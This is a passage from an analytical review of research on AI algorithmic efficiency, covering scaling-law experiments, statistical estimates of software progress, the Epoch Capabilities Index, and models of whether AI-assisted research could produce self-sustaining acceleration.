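- the activation function, which each unit in the network applies to its input
- the method for marking the order of words
- normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network within a workable range
- the schedule for the learning rate
- the optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters

Different schedules made almost no difference. Normalisation and the optimizer mattered most, but each saved less than a factor of two.

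The team also compared the Transformer, the design behind current language systems, with the LSTM, its main predecessor. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, whereas a Transformer lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, cut the compute a small network needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so a model that multiplies published gains would overstate the total.

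The total rises to about 76-fold with other researchers' estimates for better datasets, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This total is still almost 300 times smaller than the historical estimate.

### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached with compute C:

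L − 1.9 = a × C<sup>−α</sup>

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no system can remove, and a is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for a "retro" version without the later refinements. The two curves were nearly parallel on logarithmic axes, so the refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. For the LSTM, α was only 0.067, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The curves give an advantage of about 77-fold when extended to the compute budgets of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced.

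The move from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's also brings larger gains at larger scales. The team derived a formula that puts the gain at about 1.2-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable system in 2023. The table below shows how they divide the total 3,360-fold gain at that larger scale, with shares measured logarithmically.

| Change | Gain | Share |
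|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The 3.7-fold figure depends on two doubtful choices. The first is to assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice exactly. For Gopher's compute budget, that advice implies a network of about 800 billion parameters, almost three times Gopher's size. The second is to use the uncorrected Chinchilla constants, when the corrected ones give about 2.4-fold. Neither choice matters much for the main result, which is based on the LSTM comparison.

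### Why compute and efficiency don't simply multiply

Cunningham and colleagues summarise this work as showing that efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over 11 years, those rates compound to roughly 90-fold and 24,000-fold. The current version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues gives a lower frontier figure of 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Whichever frontier rate is right, the same inventions have produced much faster progress for developers with large budgets than for those with small ones.

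This is a problem for effective compute, which multiplies training compute by a single number for efficiency. With the exponents above, ten times the compute improves a Transformer as much as 24 times the compute improves an LSTM. Suppose a developer trains the same Transformer design every year with ten times more compute. The developer's efficiency rises 2.4-fold a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against the previous year's Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example where the same series of systems shows growth of 63% a year or zero, depending on the reference design.

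In the equations from the first section, only research effort raises A. If growth in training compute raises it too, an analyst who fits those equations to the historical record will credit researchers with gains that came from larger runs. The fitted model will then predict too much progress after compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the difference using an earlier version of the results, which had larger totals. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers.

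The same finding would make a legal limit on training compute stay effective for longer, since developers below the limit would gain less from new methods. But Forethought points out that the past may be a poor guide to methods that become useful only at scales nobody has reached. A modeler could represent gains that depend on scale by giving each major method its own curve instead of multiplying all compute by one number. That would add at least two parameters per method, and the historical record already has too few data points for the simpler version.

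### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts the study as evidence for scale dependence but criticises how far it extrapolates. The largest LSTM runs used only about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Grok 4 used nearly 40,000 times more compute than the 2023 figure assumes.

The result is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% up or down, holding the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the switch to Transformers mattered more at larger scales, but not to treat 3,360 as a measurement.

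Tuning is another weakness, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs but acknowledge that a thorough search might find settings that help LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the gap.

Forethought suspects an error in the opposite direction, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain. Two other studies that Forethought cites estimate gains of 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>, and both find that the gain grows with compute. If it does, even more of the progress depends on scale. The wide gap between the two estimates also shows how uncertain the gain from a single innovation can be.

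### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same dataset, so their experiments couldn't detect any benefit from better text. Comparing loss across datasets would not have solved this, because some text is easier to predict. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds this plausible, particularly because developers now filter their text heavily and use stronger systems to write some of it. However, it isn't convinced that data explains the whole gain.

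Patel and Han tested the idea directly. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained networks with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per run, they found that newer data had reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes only 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and dataset together reduced it about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. The gains overlap here too, even though Patel and Han found little sign that particular recipes needed particular datasets.

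Data quality probably matters less at the frontier than in these small runs. A small network has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may benefit from almost any text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped when compute was low but hurt when there was enough of it.

The experiment also undervalues better recipes, because many innovations prevent a huge run from breaking down or let developers spread it over more chips, without saving operations. Patel and Han suggest that work on network design mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. In a scaling law, that would appear as growth in compute rather than in efficiency.

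The benchmark results also suggest that lower loss may not always mean greater ability. In the largest runs, the recipe from a system called NeoX scored worse on the benchmarks than the older GPT-2 recipe, despite having a lower loss on a separate set of educational web pages. Patel and Han think noise in the benchmarks may explain this. But loss averages over every token, including many that are irrelevant to any task, so a model of progress needs separate evidence for how loss translates into completed work.

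### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Most of these laws cover only pretraining, while developers now get much of their progress from later stages. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula, and Forethought found no study that gives its efficiency gain as a function of compute.

Scale probably matters, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful attempt only if the system sometimes succeeds. A system that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, while one that solves it once in 20 has a 99% chance. A larger network that starts with a higher success rate may therefore learn from problems that a smaller one cannot learn from. Forethought reports that smaller networks also stop improving at a much lower level of performance. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better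 reinforcement learning methods changed the slope of the training curve, which a single efficiency multiplier would not capture either.

Reasoning systems work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early ones did as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as conventional systems with about ten times the training compute. But they used far more inference compute for each answer, which N and D don't capture. A formula for current systems would need at least four inputs: parameters, pretraining tokens, compute for reinforcement learning and compute per answer.

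Outsiders can't fit such a formula because the leading laboratories publish too little about how much compute they use after pretraining. Small public experiments may not help much either, since reinforcement learning that works on a frontier system might have been a waste of compute on GPT-2.

The missing figures matter for forecasts. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 50% of a developer's training compute, that shift alone increases reinforcement learning compute 50-fold, but the developer can't repeat it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning catches up with the available compute. Neither a trend line fitted during the catch-up period nor a scaling law based only on pretraining would predict such a slowdown.

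## Statistical studies of the past: dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Statistical studies use data on the systems that developers released, whereas training experiments measure what particular methods save in small networks. An analyst records each system's release date, training compute and performance, estimates how much of the improvement came from compute, and counts the rest as algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labour leaves unexplained. Besides better algorithms, the remainder in AI includes better data, errors in the compute figures and any mistake about the effect of compute. Published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

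### Compute needed to reach a fixed score

Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which covered six areas of computing and estimated that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. If those proportions refer to growth rates, then in an area where hardware brought a 100-fold gain, algorithms brought a further 10-fold to 100-fold gain. The study appeared a year after AlexNet, too early to provide much evidence about large neural networks.

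In 2020, Hernandez and Brown narrowed the question to a single score, AlexNet's accuracy, and compared how efficiently 15 open-source image classifiers reached it. They found a 44-fold gain in efficiency, which Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* converts into a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The result depends on the chosen score. Suppose an old method's error rate is 10% + 30%/√T, where T is training compute in arbitrary units, and a new method's is 5% + 30%/√T. To reach an error rate of 30%, the old method needs 1.6 times as much compute as the new one. To reach 12%, it needs 12 times as much, and it can't reach 10% with any amount of compute. Ho reports in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the choice of threshold can change the estimated halving time for image classifiers by a factor of ten.

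The direction of the comparison matters too. An analyst can ask how much compute the methods of 2020 need to match a system of 2024, or how much the methods of 2024 need to match a system of 2020. The two comparisons give the same estimate of algorithmic progress only if the new methods reduce the compute needed by the same proportion at both levels of performance.

### Fitting a scaling law to many systems

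In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to many image classifiers at once, which gives one rate for all levels of performance and avoids the need to choose a threshold. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), or 2.5-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6-fold). Ho warns that this approach needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

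Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same idea to language systems in 2024. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced its parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow as methods improve:

N<sub>eff</sub> = N × e<sup>gt</sup> and D<sub>eff</sub> = D × e<sup>ht</sup>

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. Its median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7-fold growth a year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Later authors usually round the 2.7 to 3.

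Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with newer data, and it is now much wider, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The formula also assumes that every developer has the same methods on the same date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimated effect of compute may include the effect of their skill. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has also modeled time horizons, argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

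The fit attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted it to more efficient use of parameters. The combined rate was more stable, so the study is better evidence for g + h than for either term alone.

### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with benchmark results. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put 179 systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and then described each system's capability C as

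C = k × ln T + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with training compute T, and b measures how good the system's methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e<sup>Δb/k</sup>.

To estimate k, the researchers needed systems that differed in compute but not in methods, so they used three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four systems in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable systems at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6-fold a year.

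A small error in k has a large effect on the estimated rate because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The separate families gave rates from 4-fold to 20-fold, and their confidence intervals together ran from 1-fold to 50-fold. Llama 3.1 produced the highest figure, and the researchers couldn't explain why its slope was so low.

Other ways of estimating the gain gave different answers on much the same data. Estimating k from all systems together gave 0.22 and an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year. This slope is probably too steep, because newer systems tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it includes some of the improvement that came from the methods. Adding release date to the regression gave 20-fold a year. Following individual capability levels, as Hernandez and Brown had done, gave a median of 10-fold, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

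Estimates of algorithmic progress over short intervals are especially unreliable. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the efficiency gain over a year would be more than 200 million-fold.

The family-based figure has the best design because it is meant to hold methods constant. But it comes from 12 systems from one company, all well behind the current leaders.

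### Catching up with an existing system

Efficiency appears to improve fastest when measured by how much compute later developers need to match an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, fitted lines through the most compute-efficient systems at each date from 2023 to 2025. It found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including those from post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining.

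Epoch AI lists the author's overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and notes that such lines often pass through only a few systems. In the online discussion of the MIRI estimate, a defender of the result cited three capability levels that still gave 17-fold to 26-fold without the systems critics had questioned. One critic considered even those rates somewhat high. Developers may have tuned later systems more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning systems use extra compute when answering, which training compute does not include.

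Developers can also catch up with less compute by training a system to imitate a stronger one. DistilBERT, a small language system trained to copy a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. A developer at the frontier has no stronger system to copy, so it can't use this method to reach new capabilities with the same amount of compute. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will reproduce a dangerous ability, but they are too high for a model of how fast the leaders improve.

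### Post-training and better data

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between 3-fold and 4-fold a year: Epoch AI's, which is based on training loss; a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and one that researchers derived from falling AI prices after allowing for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they don't measure the same thing.

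In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a researcher's judgement, not the output of a fitted model. Public data on post-training compute are too scarce for a reliable estimate, and the researcher acknowledges that the guess might change from day to day.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
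|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification at all levels | 2.5-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark capability at the frontier | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

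Reasoning training initially reduced the compute needed on some benchmarks roughly 10-fold, which could account for much of the difference between annual rates of 3-fold and 10-fold. If other methods improved 3-fold a year for two years, the total gain with reasoning training would be 3 × 3 × 10 = 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year. The rate would then return to 3-fold unless there was another invention of that size.

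The two rates may also describe different periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. If k was 0.168 and training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year before the break and 13-fold a year after it. But the break is uncertain, since their method detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

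Even a steady 10-fold gain per year is hard to attribute to algorithms in the narrow sense. It would compound to a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not radically different. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data.

The choice of term affects the model. If A includes better data and the model has a separate variable for data quality, the same improvement is counted twice. A modeler who assumes that researchers produce all growth in A will credit them with gains from text and training tasks that the company bought from suppliers.

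### A production function and a scaling law

A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* points out that most of the algorithms depended on cheap computing, so even an exact division of progress between compute and algorithms would not show what caused it. Explaining the innovations requires a model that includes researchers and their equipment.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use a production function, the standard economic formula for how inputs combine:

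Y = A × K<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1−α</sup>

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is a general productivity term rather than algorithmic efficiency. They calculate K from US investment in computers, the price of computing power, and depreciation. They measure L as the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in the US.

They set α from income shares instead of fitting it to the record of AI progress. In competitive markets, an input's exponent in this formula equals its share of income. Payroll is about 80% of the value added by the US research and development services industry, which leaves 0.2 for α. The only number they fit is the average level of A.

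The formula tracks papers, patents, chess ratings and benchmark results fairly well, explaining from 66% of the variation for image classification to 93% for patents. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two series that both rise steadily for decades will usually correlate closely.

Papers and patents double about every ten years and computing power about every two. With α at 0.2, five doublings of computing power double output, as observed, but only if the workforce, L, stays constant. If L also doubled over ten years, the formula would give a 3.5-fold rise in output.

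The machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing has grown, although their model holds it constant. Nvidia's revenue, a rough indicator of that share, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

They compare this production function with a scaling law of the form Y = C<sup>α′</sup>, where C is the compute used to train one design for one task. Most estimates of α′ lie between 0.05 and 0.15. Using ten times as much compute raises output by 58% in the production function and by 26% in a scaling law with α′ = 0.1. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74% in the production function, but the scaling law has no term for researchers because it holds the methods fixed.

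Douglas and Verstyuk take the similarity between 0.2 and 0.1 as further support for their model, though they acknowledge that the exponents need not agree. This support is weak because an exponent depends on the unit of output, and there is no natural way to convert a number of papers into a network's error rate. Douglas and Verstyuk also cite a study of reinforcement learning with an exponent of 0.6.

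The figure of 0.2 may not suit AI companies either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a system. The same cost-share argument would give compute and other capital an exponent of about two thirds. A 1% increase in computing power would then raise output more than a 1% increase in researchers, the opposite of what Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents imply.

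A production function and a scaling law can fit into one model because they describe different steps. The production function can represent how research improves methods, and the scaling law can represent how much capability those methods yield for a given amount of compute.

### Checking the rates against the ECI

Efficiency estimates can be tested against the observed growth of the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues regressed the index on the natural logarithm of training compute across many systems and found a slope of about 6.5. If better methods have the same effect as more compute, the index should rise each year by

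6.5 × (ln g<sub>T</sub> + ln g<sub>A</sub>)

where g<sub>T</sub> is the factor by which training compute grows in a year and g<sub>A</sub> is the same for efficiency. With compute growth of 4.5-fold and efficiency growth of 3-fold, the result is 6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10), or about 17 points a year. With efficiency growth of 10-fold, it is about 25.

Epoch AI estimates the actual trend at 14 to 15 points a year, and recent scores agree. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September 2026, 16 more than GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. Taken at face value, the trend implies that efficiency grew only about 2-fold a year, but the other two terms are also doubtful.

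The slope is the weakest term. At 6.5 points per logarithmic unit, 4.5-fold annual growth in compute would by itself add 9.8 points a year. But before April 2024, the frontier rose by only about 7 points a year, roughly half its later rate. With that slope and that growth in compute, efficiency would have had to fall.

The slopes from *A Rosetta Stone* are lower. After April 2024, the frontier grew 0.689 units a year on the paper's scale and 14 to 15 points a year on the current scale, so one unit is worth roughly 21 points. The table below shows how much efficiency growth each slope implies if compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

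| Slope, in ECI points | How researchers estimated it | Efficiency growth if the ECI rises 14 points a year | Efficiency growth if it rises 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | All systems together (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4.6 | All systems together (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 4.7-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 3.5 | Within Llama families (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 12-fold | 16-fold |

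The observed trend is therefore compatible with slow or very fast efficiency growth, depending on a slope that nobody has measured on current systems.

Compute growth could also be lower than 4.5-fold. That figure comes mostly from older systems, and Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. With the original slope, 3-fold growth in both compute and efficiency would give 14.3 points, and 10-fold growth in efficiency with no growth in compute would give 15.0. Both results match the record. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, but that spending also pays for experiments and serving customers.

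The 3-fold efficiency figure covers only pretraining up to 2023, whereas the observed trend includes the years when reasoning training spread. The formula also assumes that efficiency is the same at every scale, but the comparison of Transformers with older designs contradicts this.

The check is circular when it uses the numbers from *A Rosetta Stone*. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year over the whole period, and the paper attributed 0.297 of that to better methods. At the paper's slope of 0.168, the remaining 0.253 implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Putting that growth and the 6-fold yearly efficiency gain back into the formula gives 0.55 because the efficiency rate was calculated to produce that total.

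The version with a slope of 6.5 and efficiency growth of 3-fold is less circular, since the 3-fold figure comes from text-prediction loss instead of benchmark scores. Still, both numbers come from overlapping sets of systems and compute estimates, and the slope already includes some of the efficiency gain. In the extreme case, efficiency would have grown 3-fold whenever compute grew 4.5-fold, so 3.8 of the 6.5 points would be due to compute and 2.7 to the better methods that came with it. Using 3.8 as the slope gives 9.8 points a year, so removing the double counting turns an overestimate of the observed trend into an underestimate. Real systems don't follow such a strict pattern, and the correct slope probably lies between 3.8 and 6.5. Within that range, the check is consistent with efficiency growth anywhere from 2-fold to nearly 10-fold a year.

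## Studies of the research process: ideas, experiments and AI's own contribution

An efficiency gain of 3-fold a year describes the past. A modeler can't infer from it what would make methods improve faster or slower, and it may soon be out of date if AI systems are taking over part of the research. To allow for that, a model has to include the research process.

### Why steady progress takes growing effort

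The usual starting point is the Jones equation from the first section, which relates efficiency A to research effort R, with k a constant:

dA/dt = k × A<sup>1−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

The exponent λ describes how the number of people working at the same time affects progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice as many improvements. λ is lower if people duplicate each other's work. The exponent 1 − β describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Better methods can make the next improvement easier by making experiments cheaper, or they can make it harder because researchers have already found the obvious ideas.

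When β is above 0, steady growth takes more and more effort. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and efficiency triples every year. After four years, efficiency is 81 times its starting level, and developers need 81 times the original effort to maintain the same growth rate.

Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that β is well above 0 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For software and AI algorithms, they cite Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), whose estimates also imply that better methods don't speed up their own improvement without some other feedback.

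Steady growth is enough to estimate the ratio λ/β, but not λ or β separately. The ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the return to research.

### Can more researchers make up for missing experiments?

Research effort combines labour L, from people or AI systems, with experimental compute E. AI may soon supply far more labour while the number of chips grows much more slowly. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. A standard formula, with equal weights, is

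R = (½ × L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × E<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how research effort changes when only labour increases. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E.

| σ | Effort with twice the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 | 1.46-fold | 30-fold |

With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort, because every idea still has to wait for an experiment.

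Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ in their 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They studied how AI companies' use of labour and compute varied with relative prices. σ is high if companies switch strongly towards whichever input becomes cheaper. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the findings were inconclusive. The data were poor, and nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

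That second uncertainty affects the estimated cost of an experiment. If small experiments are enough, the cost of each one falls by about a third a year, because a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. If an experiment must instead be a fixed fraction of a frontier run, and frontier runs grow 5-fold a year, its cost rises about 3.4-fold a year. The same purchases would be a response to falling prices in the first case and to rising prices in the second, so the two cases lead to different estimates of σ.

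Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomised amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour, and the cheapest would ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Judging by the table, the managers' answers wouldn't reveal much about σ. When labour doubles, the results for a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 2 differ by less than 10%, well within the error of a guess. They differ 15-fold when labour rises a hundredfold, but AI labour is probably the only kind that a company could vary by that much.

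### A graph of feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues represent AI research as a graph. Each arrow runs from an input to what it helps produce, and its strength is an elasticity. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total feedback on efficiency.

Their baseline model has two loops. In one, existing methods directly affect the discovery of new ones, as in the Jones equation. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better methods produce more capable AI, which then helps find better methods. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, efficiency undergoes a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which its growth rate rises as efficiency rises, even when the number of people and chips stays fixed. A 32-fold rise in efficiency doubles the growth rate if the total is 1.2 and halves it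 if the total is 0.8.

Under these definitions, I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is incomplete. Even if a machine could do all AI research, ideas would still get harder to find. If the difficulty rose faster than the machine's ability, progress would slow even with no humans involved.

For measurement, the researchers assume that people, AI systems and experimental compute all act on efficiency through R. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration then becomes a product of three terms:

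(λ/β) × ε<sub>RC</sub> × ε<sub>CA</sub> > 1

The product can be read from right to left. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by ε<sub>CA</sub> percent, each 1% of additional capability raises research effort by ε<sub>RC</sub> percent, and each 1% of additional effort eventually raises efficiency by λ/β percent. If the product is above 1, the original 1% gain leads to a further gain of more than 1%.

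### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research from efficiency growth of 3-fold a year and an assumption that research effort also grew 3-fold, which gives ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the last term, they define capability as e raised to a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each additional point raises capability by the same percentage. The slope of 6.5 from the previous section is then the elasticity, because 1% more effective compute adds 0.065 points and raises capability by about 6.5%.

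The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The researchers have almost no direct evidence on this term, so they make a rough comparison. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering. Its engineers later reported a 4-fold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a 4-fold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup> per point, or a gain of about 9%, which is below the threshold.

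The true figure is probably even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's work rather than to research as a whole. If labour makes up a third of research costs and the inputs combine as in the σ = 1 case, a 4-fold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, but less so than its ingredients suggest. The slope multiplied by efficiency growth is simply the number of ECI points that better methods add each year, so

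threshold = growth rate of research effort / ECI points per year from better methods

With the researchers' numbers, this threshold is 1.10/7.1, or 15%. If the index rises 14 points a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the three slopes in the previous section attribute 4.2, 7.1 or 8.7 of those points to better methods, which gives thresholds of 26%, 16% and 13%. Even if better methods produced all 14 points, the threshold would be 8%. The comparison is more sensitive to research effort. If effort had only doubled each year, the original threshold would fall from 15% to 10%, barely above the 9% it is compared with.

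Spending provides another check on the middle term, ε<sub>RC</sub>. Cunningham and colleagues show that it equals γ × S, where S is the share of the research budget that pays for running AI systems. The exponent γ measures how far a better system can replace more copies of a weaker one, and estimates from 2023 imply a value of 0.15 to 0.3. For ε<sub>RC</sub> to reach 0.15, a company would therefore have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. Companies' actual shares are unknown but probably far smaller. However, the estimates of γ predate modern coding agents and combine studies of different tasks.

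The weakest assumption in the comparison is that the 4-fold gain from AI was spread evenly over the 16 points. If the whole gain had come in the last eight, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

The core loop needs only narrow capability, the kind that improves algorithms, so passing the threshold would not mean that all abilities accelerate. Broad capability would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving it. If the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency halves with every tenfold rise in efficiency, the total feedback must exceed 1.3 instead of 1 for this to happen.

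An acceleration may also end quickly, because AI may speed up only some of the processes involved in training. If two processes each take half of the compute and AI makes one of them 10 times more efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making that process 100 times more efficient raises the total to 1.98-fold, and the total stays below 2-fold however much that process improves. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. A low-level program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt, and expect the largest ones where a computer can easily check the results.

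Limited compute could also stop an acceleration. In an extreme version of the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods don't increase capability, and automated researchers would have to wait for larger training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have invented methods for large runs because runs were getting larger. If compute stopped growing, they might look for a different kind of method, and projections from the historical pattern would be too pessimistic.

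More capable systems bring in more revenue, which can relieve this bottleneck by paying for more chips. The calibration leaves out this economic loop, partly because it is slower, but the loop isn't negligible. Todd puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Part of this rise comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Its revenue has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, so the average rises even if neither company speeds up.

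### Trials and surveys of developers

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure what AI adds to a developer's work. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran an influential one with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made the developers less productive.

METR began a follow-up trial in late 2025, but developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that the first result had given little reason to expect. They chose which tasks to submit, and METR then decided whether they could use AI on each one. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

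This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has two 20-hour tasks, and AI cuts the first to 2 hours but doesn't help with the second. The total falls from 40 hours to 22, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the developer submits only the second task, the trial will show no speed-up. METR concluded that its newer data pointed to a real speed-up, but that the method could no longer reliably measure its size.

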